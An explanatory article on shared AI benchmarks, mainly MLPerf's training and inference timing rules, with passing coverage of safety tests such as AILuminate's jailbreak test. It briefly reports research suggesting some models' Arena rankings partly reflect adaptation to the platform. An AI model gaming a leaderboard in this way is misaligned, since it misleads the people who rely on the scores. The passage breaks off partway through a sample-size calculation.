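# Shared benchmarks and evaluation standards for AI systems: how they are built and where they mislead

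## What a shared AI benchmark is and who runs the main ones

A benchmark is a test with fixed rules that lets people compare systems. A shared benchmark is one that many organisations run under the same rules, so that a chip maker's results can be compared with a competitor's. Shared benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI) measure how fast machines run AI models, what the models can do, and how often they give harmful answers. Companies quote the scores when they launch products, customers use them to choose between suppliers, and some governments have started to build their own tests.

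A simple example comes from MLPerf, the AI industry's main family of speed tests. For several years, companies competed to train ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises what is in a picture, on ImageNet, a public collection that includes 1.28 million labelled training photographs. The clock stopped when the network could correctly label 75.9% of a separate batch of photographs. The suite's official page, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, defines each benchmark by a dataset (here ImageNet) and a quality target (here 75.9% accuracy) that a system must reach before its speed counts. The metric, or the quantity the test reports, is the elapsed time.

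The submitter is the organisation that runs the test and sends in its result for publication. The system under test is the hardware, software and model whose performance the submitter measures, and one submitter may enter several systems. In November 2026, for instance, Google (2026) published ten results in the MLPerf Training v6.1 round, across its own Ironwood chips and NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell processors. A benchmark suite is a set of tests that an organisation issues together under one set of rules. MLPerf Training is a suite that has timed the training of image recognition models, language models, image generators and recommendation systems.

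A language model's test score means little unless you know the test set-up, which is the prompts, tools, budget and scoring code used to test the model. Suppose two laboratories give the same chatbot the same school mathematics problems. One allows it a calculator and three attempts, while the other allows a single attempt with no tools and marks an answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected format. The laboratories may well report different scores for the same model.

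### Speed, ability and safety

MLPerf measures how fast a system trains a model and how fast it runs inference, which is the use of a trained model to respond to new inputs. In the ImageNet example, every competitor trained the same network to the same accuracy, so a record time was evidence about the chips, networking and software. It was not evidence that the network was unusually capable or safe.

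Capability benchmarks test the model itself, and the chips it runs on hardly matter. No consortium dominates capability testing as MLPerf does speed testing. A familiar capability test is MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and is scored by the share a model answers correctly. On Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used Arena to show that six of the ten top-ranked models were closed-weight, meaning that their developers do not release the files needed to run them. Arena's votes record which answers people prefer, and these can include wrong answers.

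AILuminate, a family of tests from MLCommons, the organisation that runs MLPerf, measures how often a model behaves unsafely. Testers send a model prompts that invite harmful replies and calculate its violation rate, the share of responses that break the benchmark's rules. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard with 59,624 test prompts and has been used to test 109 models. Its safety test exists in English, French and Chinese.

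Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index scores both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it still answers harmless ones, because a model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but be useless. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common tricks to try to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

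Shared benchmarks for safety came later than those for speed or ability. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and testers had used only 12 of them on the most advanced models by March 2024, and developers who reported safety results each tended to choose a different handful of tests. The Stanford team therefore ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models and published all the results together. Chinese authorities have also begun building a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false statements, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

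### Why rival firms wanted common tests

A vendor that tests its own product also chooses the test, and has an incentive to choose a flattering one. Even results that looked comparable often were not. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) noted that several slightly different models shared the name ResNet-50, so earlier speed claims for "ResNet-50" did not show which system was faster. This hurts a firm with a better product as much as it hurts the customer, because the customer cannot tell a real advantage from a favorable choice of workload.

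Computer makers had faced the same problem thirty years earlier. By 1988, the small test programs in use no longer resembled the work that customers did on their machines. That year four computer makers, Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun, set up what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). By SPEC's own account, its founders realized that "an ounce of honest data" was worth more than a pound of hype. The first suite, in 1989, gave each computer a single score relative to a well-known older machine, the VAX 11/780, which was set at 1. That score combined results for two kinds of arithmetic, though a computer could be better at one than the other, and it later proved too coarse a guide to general performance. SPEC now has more than 120 members and publishes hundreds of results each quarter.

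The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) was founded the same year and set benchmarks for databases, as SPEC did for workstations. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in 1989 and imitated a simple accounting system. A company ran the program on its own machine, then submitted the result with a description of the machine and the cost of buying and maintaining it for five years. TPC-A was too simple to represent real workloads almost from the start, and in 1992 the council issued TPC-C, which imitates a warehouse business processing orders. Both bodies gave competitors a permanent forum for writing tests together and replacing them as they aged.

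AI added a difficulty that SPEC and the TPC had not faced to the same degree. A conventional program usually has one correct output, so machines can be compared by how quickly they produce it. A neural network can come out of training more or less accurate, and many techniques that speed up training also make the network less accurate. For example, doing the arithmetic with fewer digits lets the network process more pictures per second, but it may never become as accurate as it would have been, and the gap may show only late in training. A test that measured only pictures per second would give the faster method a better score even if the resulting network was less accurate.

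DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford researchers opened in November 2017, dealt with this by measuring how long it took to train a model to a fixed accuracy. On ImageNet, the winner was the entry that reached 93% fastest, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Other researchers had used the measure before, but *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes DAWNBench as the first such contest with many entrants. By the April 2018 deadline, entries from Google, Intel, the research group fast.ai and others had brought the time below 30 minutes, and later entries took under three minutes.

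The race had a weakness as a test of hardware, since entrants could change almost anything, including the network. Some of the fastest entries trained on shrunken images first and enlarged them as training went on. This technique is a real advance, but it obscures how much of a winning time was due to the hardware. The technique also made some entries less reliable. When Coleman and colleagues ran one of the fast.ai entries five times, it reached the required accuracy in only three runs.

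MLPerf combined the two traditions. Its founders took the consortium of competitors from SPEC and the TPC, and they took from DAWNBench the practice of timing how long a system needs to reach a fixed accuracy, which MLPerf calls time to train. According to the timeline in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley met in February 2018 to discuss an industry benchmark and launched the training suite on 2 May. The first results, from Google, Intel, NVIDIA and others, followed on 12 December. To keep comparisons of equipment fair, the founders published a reference implementation, the official code that fixes the model and procedure for each test. Entries in the closed division must match the reference model, while those in the open division may change it, which leaves room for the inventiveness that DAWNBench had encouraged.

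That first suite had seven tests: one of image recognition, two of finding objects in pictures, two of translation, one of recommending films and one of playing Go. Two of these tests had problems. Coleman and colleagues left the recommendation test out of their analysis because it did not reflect commercial use, and nobody entered the Go test with specialised AI chips, because simulating the games took up most of the running time.

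### What MLCommons publishes today

On 3 December 2020 the people behind MLPerf launched MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, as its parent body. According to Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), MLPerf had by then collected over 2,000 results, and the best ResNet training time had improved more than thirteenfold. MLCommons also took on public datasets and shared software tools. In November 2023 it added a working group on AI safety, which later produced AILuminate.

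MLCommons' *Our Members* counts more than 125 members, including technology companies and academics. The firms whose products the tests rank do much of MLCommons' work. Engineers from Meta and NVIDIA lead the training group, according to *MLPerf Training*. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the safety group, alongside academics and civil society experts. The site menu on MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive*, a page last updated in October 2026, lists twelve suites. The descriptions below follow MLCommons' own where it gives one.

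| Suite | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MLPerf Training | Time to train a model to a quality target |
| MLPerf Training: HPC | The same, on large scientific supercomputers |
| MLPerf Inference: Datacenter | How fast servers process inputs with a trained model |
| MLPerf Inference: Edge | The same, for equipment outside the data centre |
| MLPerf Inference: Mobile | The same, for phones and other consumer mobile devices |
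| MLPerf Inference: Tiny | The same, for devices that use very little power |
| MLPerf Client | AI performance of personal computers |
| MLPerf Automotive | Performance and resource use of computing platforms for cars |
| MLPerf Storage | How fast storage systems supply data during training |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Speed of generative AI services that customers reach through a programming interface |
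| AlgoPerf | How much a better training algorithm shortens training |
| AILuminate | Safety of responses, and resistance to attempts to get round safeguards |

The same menu sorts the working groups into four families:

- MLPerf: Agent, Automotive, Client, Infra, Inference, Mobile, Power, Storage, Tiny and Training.
- AI Risk & Reliability: Analytics, Financial Services, Privacy and Confidentiality, Safety, and Security.
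- Data: Croissant (a format for describing datasets), Datasets, Medical AI, and MLCube (a common way to package models).
- Research: Algorithms, Chakra (a format for recording how an AI workload runs), Data-centric ML, and Science.

Working groups and suites do not match one to one. MLPerf Agent, for example, has a working group but no suite in the list. Endpoints is the newest speed suite. MLCommons showed a first version on 19 March 2026, with results from AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and NVIDIA. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* describes a plan to accept results continuously, whereas MLPerf Inference has two fixed rounds a year.

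MLCommons' safety group is trying to reach a wider audience than the engineers who read MLPerf tables. *AI Risk & Reliability* lists the group's aims as guiding developers, helping customers choose products and supporting policy negotiations, with results that non-experts can act on. This makes a misleading score a more serious problem, because a buyer or an official is less likely than a chip engineer to know what the test left out.

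### Benchmarks, standards and audits

MLCommons calls MLPerf an "industry standard", meaning the test that the industry has settled on. In the strict sense, a technical standard is an agreed document on how to do something, and it may contain no test. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including how it assesses risks and keeps records. An audit is a check of one organisation by an outsider, often against a document of that kind.

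The three can be used together. For example, a bank that follows ISO/IEC 42001 and wants to put a chatbot on its website could run AILuminate's jailbreak test, which measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The test would produce datasets, configurations and logs that an auditor can inspect, and MLCommons presents it as a source of such evidence for organisations that follow the standard. The auditor would then ask whether the bank had weighed the result and acted on it. The bank might pass with a mediocre score if it had restricted what the chatbot could do, or fail with an excellent score if nobody there had read the result.

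Outside checks also tend to be less public than shared benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five language models without naming them. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but other researchers could not confirm their findings and had to take them on trust. Still, an evaluator with private access may learn more about one model than any benchmark would reveal.

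### Four ways a score can mislead

A score can mislead people even when the benchmark's rules are public. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers routinely overreach by treating success on a finite collection like ImageNet as progress in "visual understanding" in general. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found invalid questions in well-known tests, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

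Saturation means that a test no longer separates the best systems, usually because they all score close to the maximum. Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in what the test is meant to measure, and it need not involve cheating. For example, research that Stanford HAI cites suggests that some models' rankings on Arena partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

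## Timing how fast a system trains a model

MLPerf Training reports a single number for each test, the minutes a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. The design dates from 2018, and Mattson and colleagues explained the reasoning behind it in 2019. To build a test, the organisers choose a task, publish a reference implementation and fix a quality target. Submitters then run the test several times under common timing rules and report an average. MLPerf has since replaced all seven original tasks and added a check on how quickly a model learns, but the rest of the procedure has changed little.

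### Why throughput misleads

A simpler test would measure throughput, the number of training examples that a system processes per second. Anyone could measure it in a few minutes, without finishing the training. But the time to train depends on two quantities, and throughput is only one of them:

time to train = examples needed ÷ examples processed per second

Some changes that let a system process more examples per second also increase the number of examples it needs. Arithmetic with fewer digits can have this effect, and so can a larger batch size. The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before the training program adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Companies spread each batch over many chips, so a system with more chips usually needs larger batches to keep them all busy. The weights then change less often during each pass through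 the data, and the network tends to need more passes.

In MLPerf's first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the training data to reach its target with batches of about 4,000 photographs. With batches of 16,000 it could need more than 80, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30% more computation. Suppose the larger batches let a bigger system process twice as many photographs per second. Training would then be 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.54, times as fast, so a run that used to take 100 minutes would take 65, not the 50 expected from throughput alone. If throughput rose by less than 30%, training would take longer on the bigger system.

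The penalty can be larger for the models that MLPerf uses today. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who build new tests, lists how much training the reference code needs at different batch sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, increasing the batch size from 16 text sequences to 128 raised the training needed from about 162,000 sequences to 346,000. A system using the larger batches has to process text more than twice as fast to finish in the same time.

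### Choosing the tasks and fixing the model

The founders wanted tasks that mattered to companies and researchers and that made different demands on a machine. They limited the suite to seven tasks so that smaller organisations could afford to enter. Two of these were translation tests, because language software then used both recurrent networks and transformers. Recurrent networks were less accurate than the newer transformers, but they represented a group of applications that the rest of the suite missed. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, the founders picked the game of Go because the network chooses the moves in its practice games. Many of the alternatives, such as simulated physics, spend most of their time on calculations unrelated to AI.

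The recommendation test was less realistic. Commercial recommendation systems look things up in enormous tables of users and products, so moving data in and out of memory is a large part of the work. The first test used a public collection of film ratings small enough to fit in memory, which made the job unrealistically easy for the hardware. MLPerf later switched to click records, first one terabyte and then four.

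Once the task is settled, the organisers write the reference implementation. It is deliberately plain code, and its speed is not a valid measure of a machine's performance. Submitters normally rewrite it to suit their own chips, and in the closed division their version must be mathematically equivalent to the original.

Equivalence is harder to achieve than it sounds, because common software packages implement the same textbook method differently. Many training programs use momentum, which blends each new correction to a weight with earlier corrections. Let *g* be the correction that the current batch suggests, *m* the running blend, *w* the weight, *a* the fraction of the old blend to keep, and *r* the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Mattson and colleagues found two versions in use:

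- Caffe: new *m* = *a* × *m* + *r* × *g*, then new *w* = *w* − *m*
- PyTorch and TensorFlow: new *m* = *a* × *m* + *g*, then new *w* = *w* − *r* × *m*

The two versions give the same steps as long as the learning rate stays constant, but most people lower it during training. Suppose *g* is always 1, *a* is 0.9, and *r* has been 0.1 for a long time. Both versions then take steps of size 1. If *r* drops to 0.01, the next step in Caffe is 0.91, because the blend still contains corrections scaled by the old rate. The next step in PyTorch is 0.1. This difference often has little effect on the final network, but it can hinder training with large batches. A reference implementation defines which version counts as correct.

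### Setting the quality target

Mattson and colleagues set each target close to the best accuracy known for the model. They stayed slightly below some published records so that a properly run system would reach the target every time, whichever software it used. They raised the ResNet-50 target from 74.9% in the first round to 75.9% in the second.

Lower targets would have made the tests cheaper to run. The founders rejected them partly because a shortcut such as low-precision arithmetic may do damage that appears only after tens of passes through the training data. With a low target, a system could win using a shortcut that would make the fully trained model worse.

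The other objection was that the measurement is noisy. Mattson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 five times with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy fluctuated far more in the first 30 passes through the data than later. If the target accuracy is reached in that early stretch, one run may by luck get there several passes before another on the same machine.

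A target can also be too high. Near the end of training, accuracy may rise by only 0.05 percentage points per pass, so a run that is 0.2 points behind another needs four more passes to catch up. *Contributing* therefore tells designers to plot accuracy against the amount of training and pick a target just past the "knee" of the curve, where the steep early rise starts to level off. They then test the target with 10 to 100 random seeds, and every run has to reach it.

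### Starting and stopping the clock

Under the original rules, the clock starts when the system first touches the training data or the validation data, the examples set aside for checking accuracy. It stops when the model reaches the quality target on the validation data. The rules leave three kinds of preparation untimed:

- **Starting the system.** A large cluster may run diagnostics on every machine before a job begins, and how long this takes depends on the administrators more than on the hardware.
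- **Creating the model.** Some software spends several minutes compiling the model into a form that will run quickly. This hardly matters in an industrial job that lasts for weeks, but MLPerf's public datasets are small and it could dominate a short test. The rules exclude up to 20 minutes, a cap that discourages compilation methods too slow for practical use.
- **Reformatting the data.** Engineers usually convert a dataset once and then reuse it many times. They may not move work out of the timed period by, for example, cropping every photograph in advance when the reference code crops them during training.

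These exclusions matter more now that runs are shorter. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported completing one test in 0.4 minutes (24 seconds) on 512 processors. Under the original limit, creating the model, which is untimed, could take 50 times as long as the timed run. Such a result is useful for comparing systems, but a customer would wait much longer than that between starting a job and getting a model.

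The clock keeps running while the system checks the model's accuracy, so designers also have to decide how often it should check. *Contributing* gives the example of a test based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which needed about 580,000 training examples to reach its target. With 14 checks per run, checking would take up about 5% of the training time, but a run that narrowly missed the target would have to process another 41,000 examples, or 7% of the total, before the next check. The working group chose 24 checks, which took up about 8% of the training time and reduced the extra examples needed after a near miss to 4% of the total. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, checking took so long that the designers moved it outside the timed period. The system saved copies of the model as it trained, and the submitter tested them afterwards.

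### Repeating the run and averaging

Training times vary from run to run, even on one machine with fixed settings. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and large systems may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. An MLPerf result is therefore the average of several runs, excluding the fastest and the slowest.

Suppose a submitter trains an image recognition network five times, and the runs take 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.9 and 13.0 minutes. Without the fastest and slowest runs, the average is (10.2 + 10.4 + 10.9) ÷ 3, or 10.5 minutes. The average of all five is 10.9 minutes because the one unlucky run pulls it up. Discarding the fastest run also keeps a submitter from benefiting from a single lucky one.

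Mattson and colleagues chose the number of runs by studying how much the reference code's results varied. Vision tests needed five runs for 90% of results from the same system to fall within 5% of each other. They required ten runs for the other tests, and 90% of those results still fell only within 10% of each other. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still gives a rough margin of plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tests and 5% for the rest, so chance alone could explain a 3% gap between two language model results.

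The number of runs now depends on cost as well as noise. Dell Technologies listed 40 runs for a medical imaging test in a 2022 round, and *Contributing* explains that this test had a very small dataset and highly variable results. Submitters needed only three runs for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model about 50 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so only the middle run remains after the fastest and slowest are dropped.

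The Llama 3.1 405B test uses only three runs, but its results are fairly steady. *Contributing* measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the average. The amount of training needed had a coefficient of 3% to 4%, compared with 8% to 10% for a test that adapts an older model, Llama 2 70B. Averaging *n* runs divides the spread by the square root of *n*, so ten runs at 10% give an average with a spread of about 3.2%, while three runs at 4% give 2.3%. Discarding the extremes changes these figures only slightly, so three runs of the more expensive 405B test are at least as informative as ten of the 70B test.

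Unlike SPEC in 1989, MLPerf does not combine its test results into an overall score. Mattson and colleagues argued that no set of weights would suit every customer, since one may care only about recommendations and another only about language. An overall score would also be hard to interpret when a submitter had skipped some tests, which can be reasonable if, for example, its chip targets only certain applications.

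### Divisions and availability categories

Submitters in both divisions must use the same dataset and quality measure as the reference implementation. Closed entries must also match its model, starting procedure, training method and data handling. DAWNBench's trick of training on shrunken photographs first would belong in the open division, because it changes how the network learns as well as how fast the machine runs.

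A separate label tells readers whether they could obtain the system:

| Category | Original rule |
|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy the hardware or rent it in the cloud, with reasonable delivery times, and the software is a supported release |
| Preview | The system will qualify as available within 60 days or by the next submission deadline, whichever is later, and the submitter must then enter it again |
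| Research | Some parts are not intended for sale, or the system is larger than any available configuration |

*Benchmark Suite Results* now calls the last category "Research, Development, or Internal". Without the software requirement for available systems, a company could write special code that worked only on the benchmark. A chip maker can use the preview category to publish results shortly before a product goes on sale, but it must enter the system again once customers can get it.

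### Limits on tuning, and borrowed settings

Mattson (2020) listed a submitter's steps: read the rules and join the working group, rewrite the reference code, tune it, run it the required number of times, then upload the code and logs for other submitters to review. Tuning is the step that most favours rich companies. It means choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as batch size and learning rate. Small changes in them can greatly affect speed, and a company with thousands of spare processors can try far more combinations than a start-up can.

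MLPerf has to allow some tuning, because different systems need different settings. For example, a submitter that raises the batch size from 4,000 photographs to 16,000 will often raise the learning rate fourfold as well. The rules list which settings submitters may change and which values they may use. For ResNet-50, the original list contained only the batch size and the learning rate schedule. The limits are similarly tight on a current test, Llama 3.1 8B. When AMD described its entry in late 2025, it listed three adjustable settings: the batch size, the learning rate, and the length of a warm-up period at the start.

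During the review that follows the deadline, a submitter may also adopt another's hyperparameters for a particular test and resubmit its result, as long as it changes nothing else in its hardware or software. Several submitters improved their results this way in the first two rounds. Most borrowed from systems of a similar size, but the settings sometimes worked across different types of chip and different number formats. Borrowing also weakens the incentive to spend heavily on a hyperparameter search, since competitors can use the settings it produces.

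### Reference convergence points

Even with limits on tuning, a submitter might report that its model reached the target after much less training than the reference code needs with the same settings. The submitter might have had a lucky set of runs, or might have changed the model or the data in a way that broke the rules. In either case, the short time would be weak evidence of how fast the hardware is.

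MLPerf addresses this with reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference code typically needs. David Kanter, who heads MLPerf, listed them among the improvements to the training suite in a 2021 talk. The designers produce them by running the reference code at three or more batch sizes. *Contributing* calls for at least twice as many runs as a submitter has to make, to reduce the effect of luck on the standard. A checking program then compares each entry with these figures. According to Dell Technologies, the reference sets the minimum number of passes an entry may take to reach the target. Needing more training than the reference only makes an entry's own time longer.

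For Llama 3.1 8B with batches of 64, the reference code needed 226,700 sequences on average, with a standard deviation of 10,900, so the average of ten runs should vary by only about 3,400 sequences, or 1.5%. Suppose a submitter's ten runs took nine minutes and needed an average of 204,000 sequences, 10% below the reference. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

*Benchmark Suite Results* describes a correction that adjusts the time in such cases to what it would have been with the expected amount of training. In this example, nine minutes would become 9 × 226,700 ÷ 204,000, or ten minutes. The correction removes the benefit of faster learning but keeps any benefit from faster processing.

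The closed division therefore also gives little credit for a better training method, even a legitimate one. A researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the data should enter the open division or AlgoPerf, the MLCommons suite that compares training algorithms.

### The tasks in 2026

MLCommons publishes training results about every six months, and its working group revises the list of tasks between rounds. In the November 2025 round, version 5.1, Llama 3.1 8B replaced the older language model BERT, and the image generator FLUX.1 replaced Stable Diffusion, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025).

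Version 6.0 followed in June 2026 with two new tests, both based on mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release about the round, says that all major new generative models of the previous two years used selective computation of this kind. These models test a machine differently because the system must keep sending data to whichever processors hold the right experts.

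The other new test, GPT-OSS 20B, uses a much smaller model, from OpenAI, and can run on one machine with eight processors. Its designers also made the test easier to enter by starting training from random weights, which saves submitters from downloading a large file, and by using the same text as the Llama 3.1 8B test.

NVIDIA (2026) listed seven tests for version 6.1, which came out in November 2026, and its June table also had seven. The working group replaced two between the rounds:

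| Test | What the system does | 6.0 (June) | 6.1 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Trains a large mixture-of-experts language model | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Trains a small mixture-of-experts language model | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Trains a large conventional language model | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trains a small conventional language model | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Adapts an existing language model by training a small set of added weights | Yes | Yes |
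| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Improves an existing language model through reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | Trains an image generator | Yes | Yes |
| DLRM-dcnv2 | Trains a recommendation system | Yes | No |
| DLRMv4 | Trains a newer recommendation system | No | Yes |

The Qwen test brings back reinforcement learning, which had been missing since MLPerf retired the Go test after version 2.1. It uses GRPO, in which a language model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The system therefore has to generate a lot of text as well as adjust the model's weights. NVIDIA entered results with two text-generation programs, so a time on this test partly reflects how well that software works.

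None of the large language model tests trains a model from start to finish. In June, NVIDIA completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 processors, too little time to fully train a model that size. The GPT-OSS test covers what MLCommons calls a "representative sliver" of training, and AMD describes the Llama 3.1 8B test as an early part of training.

As a result, some targets are now far from the best known accuracy. The target for Llama 3.1 405B in version 5.0 was a log perplexity of 5.6, where a lower number means better predictions of the next token. At that level, the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among 270 equally likely tokens (*e* to the power 5.6). The older GPT-3 test had a target of 2.69, equivalent to about 15 tokens. The comparison is only approximate because the tests differ in other ways, but a fully trained model would do far better than 270.

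The designers can limit the noise that made early targets unattractive in 2019. If a model is unstable at first, an MLCommons checklist suggests that they train it for a few hundred steps and have every submitter start from that point. The other concern, damage that appears late in training, is harder to address with a short test. It matters for the 4-bit number formats that several submitters used in June, which allow only 16 different values for each number. MLCommons argues that the accuracy threshold reveals which of these formats work best. The threshold does penalise formats that slow learning before the target, but a format that caused trouble only later in a full training run could still produce an excellent time.

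## Timing how fast a system answers queries

MLPerf can time a training run from start to finish. Inference, the use of a trained model to answer queries, may go on for months without a clear start or finish, and its speed depends partly on how the queries arrive. A server that sorts a million stored photographs quickly may still keep one person waiting too long for a translation. MLPerf Inference, which held its first round in October 2019, therefore tests systems under several patterns of traffic, and one official program generates them all.

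*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that more than 100 companies were designing chips for inference, compared with about 20 for training. Systems entered in the benchmark's first round ranged from phones to data centre machines, and the fastest was about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest.

### The official traffic generator

For every test, MLPerf's organisers provide the dataset, a script that checks accuracy, and LoadGen (short for "load generator"), the program that sends the queries and times the answers. The submitter provides the system under test but does not write the code that measures its speed. LoadGen can also check whether anyone has altered its source code.

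A run has five steps:

1. LoadGen tells the system which inputs to load, such as a set of photographs from ImageNet.
2. The system copies them into memory and does other preparation, such as compiling the model. LoadGen does not time this step.
3. The system signals that it is ready, and LoadGen starts sending queries. A query is a request to run the model on one or more inputs.
4. The system returns its answers. LoadGen records when each query went out and when the answer came back, and either stores the answer or discards it.
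5. LoadGen reports the statistics and whether the run was valid. The accuracy script then checks any stored answers.

The untimed preparation includes converting the inputs into whatever format suits the chip. A device with a built-in camera can be designed to deliver pictures in that format, but a website that receives compressed photographs from its users has to decode each one. The designers found no way to time the conversion that was fair to both, so they don't count it. The website's owner can therefore expect lower speeds than the published ones.

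Speed and accuracy need separate runs because checking answers takes time. In accuracy mode, LoadGen goes through the whole dataset and stores every answer. In performance mode, it sends only as many queries as the timing requires and normally discards the answers, since storing them could slow down a very fast system.

The accuracy run shows whether submitters have given up too much accuracy for speed. Many convert the model's weights to a less precise number format, which can make the model less accurate. In the first round, most entries had to keep at least 99% of the original model's accuracy. The original ResNet-50 labelled 76.46% of the test photographs correctly, so an entry needed at least 75.70%. For MobileNet, a smaller image recognition network meant for phones, the designers accepted 98% because it lost more accuracy in the conversion.

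No single limit on accuracy loss can suit every customer. Reddi and colleagues pointed out that losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for identifying pictures of cats but risky for detecting pedestrians.

### Four patterns of traffic

The designers surveyed MLPerf's members, both customers and vendors, and settled on four scenarios:

| Scenario | How queries arrive | Original metric | Typical use |
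|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each sent when the previous answer returns | Response time that 90% of queries stay within | Autocomplete on a phone |
| Multistream | A group of inputs at fixed intervals | Number of inputs per group that the system can keep up with | A car with several cameras |
| Server | One input per query, at random moments | Queries per second within a response limit | A translation website |
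| Offline | Everything at once | Inputs processed per second | Sorting a photo collection |

In the multistream scenario, the groups arrived every 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the task. If a system was still working on one group when the next was due, LoadGen skipped an interval, and no more than 1% of queries could cause a skip. A score of eight meant the system could handle eight cameras at that pace. MLPerf later changed this metric, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lists the new one as the response time that 99% of queries stay within.

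The server scenario imitates a public website. LoadGen draws the arrival times from a Poisson process, in which queries arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, so traffic is uneven. At an average of 1,000 queries per second, a 15-millisecond window contains 15 queries on average, but about one window in 90 contains 25 or more.

Each server test also has a limit on response time. In the first round, a system had to answer 99% of ResNet-50 queries within 15 milliseconds and 97% of translation queries within 250 milliseconds. The score is the highest average query rate at which the system still meets the requirement. The rules required five runs and counted the lowest result.

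### What a response limit costs

Response limits reduce throughput mainly because AI chips work most efficiently on large batches. Suppose a chip needs 2 milliseconds per batch plus 0.25 milliseconds per photograph. A batch of 32 takes 10 milliseconds, so the chip could process 3,200 photographs per second in the offline scenario.

With a 15-millisecond limit, batches of 32 are too slow. A query that arrives just after one batch has started may wait 10 milliseconds for that batch to finish and another 10 for its own. Batches of 16 take 6 milliseconds each, so the same query would be answered within 12. But the chip can then process only 2,667 photographs per second, 17% fewer than with batches of 32. In practice it would have to accept even fewer queries, to leave some capacity for bursts.

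Reddi and colleagues compared the server and offline results of 11 systems from the first round. All of them lost throughput in the server scenario, by amounts ranging from about 3% to 50% or more. The loss depended heavily on the model:

- **MobileNet:** under 10% on average.
- **ResNet-50:** about 20% on average, with a range of 3% to 35%.
- **Translation:** 39% to 55% across the five systems with results.

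Losses were larger on translation, probably because sentences vary in length and the model was more complicated. One system lost only about 10% on the image tests but as much as 40% on translation, so a buyer could not have predicted one loss from the other. A chip that leads the offline table may therefore be a poor choice for a busy website.

Buyers also had fewer server results to look at. Submitters choose which scenarios to enter, and the 166 closed results in the first round included 67 for the offline scenario but only 33 for the server scenario, which was harder to optimise and took longer to run.

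Calculating speed from model size would not have worked well either. The larger of the two object detection models needed 175 times as many operations per picture as the smaller one, but its throughput was only 50 to 60 times lower on ten systems that ran both.

### How many queries a tail-latency claim needs

Tail latency is the response time that a given share of queries, such as 99%, do not exceed. It matters for a website because the average can look good while thousands of users get slow responses. These responses are rare, so a short test records few of them. In a run of 1,000 queries, the slowest 1% is only about ten.

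The designers calculated how many queries they needed the way a pollster chooses a sample size. Each query either meets the time limit or misses it, as each voter either supports a candidate or does not. If each of *n* independent queries has probability *p* of meeting the limit, the share that meets it in a test has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Multiplying this by *z*, a number that depends on the desired confidence, gives the margin of error, *d*:

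*d* = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Solving for *n* gives the formula that MLPerf uses:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The designers chose 99% confidence, for which *z* is about 2.576 and *z*² is 6.6349. They set the margin at one-twentieth of the share of queries that may miss the limit, so *d* = (1 − *p*) ÷ 20. For a 99th-percentile claim, 1% may miss it and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005. The calculation is then:

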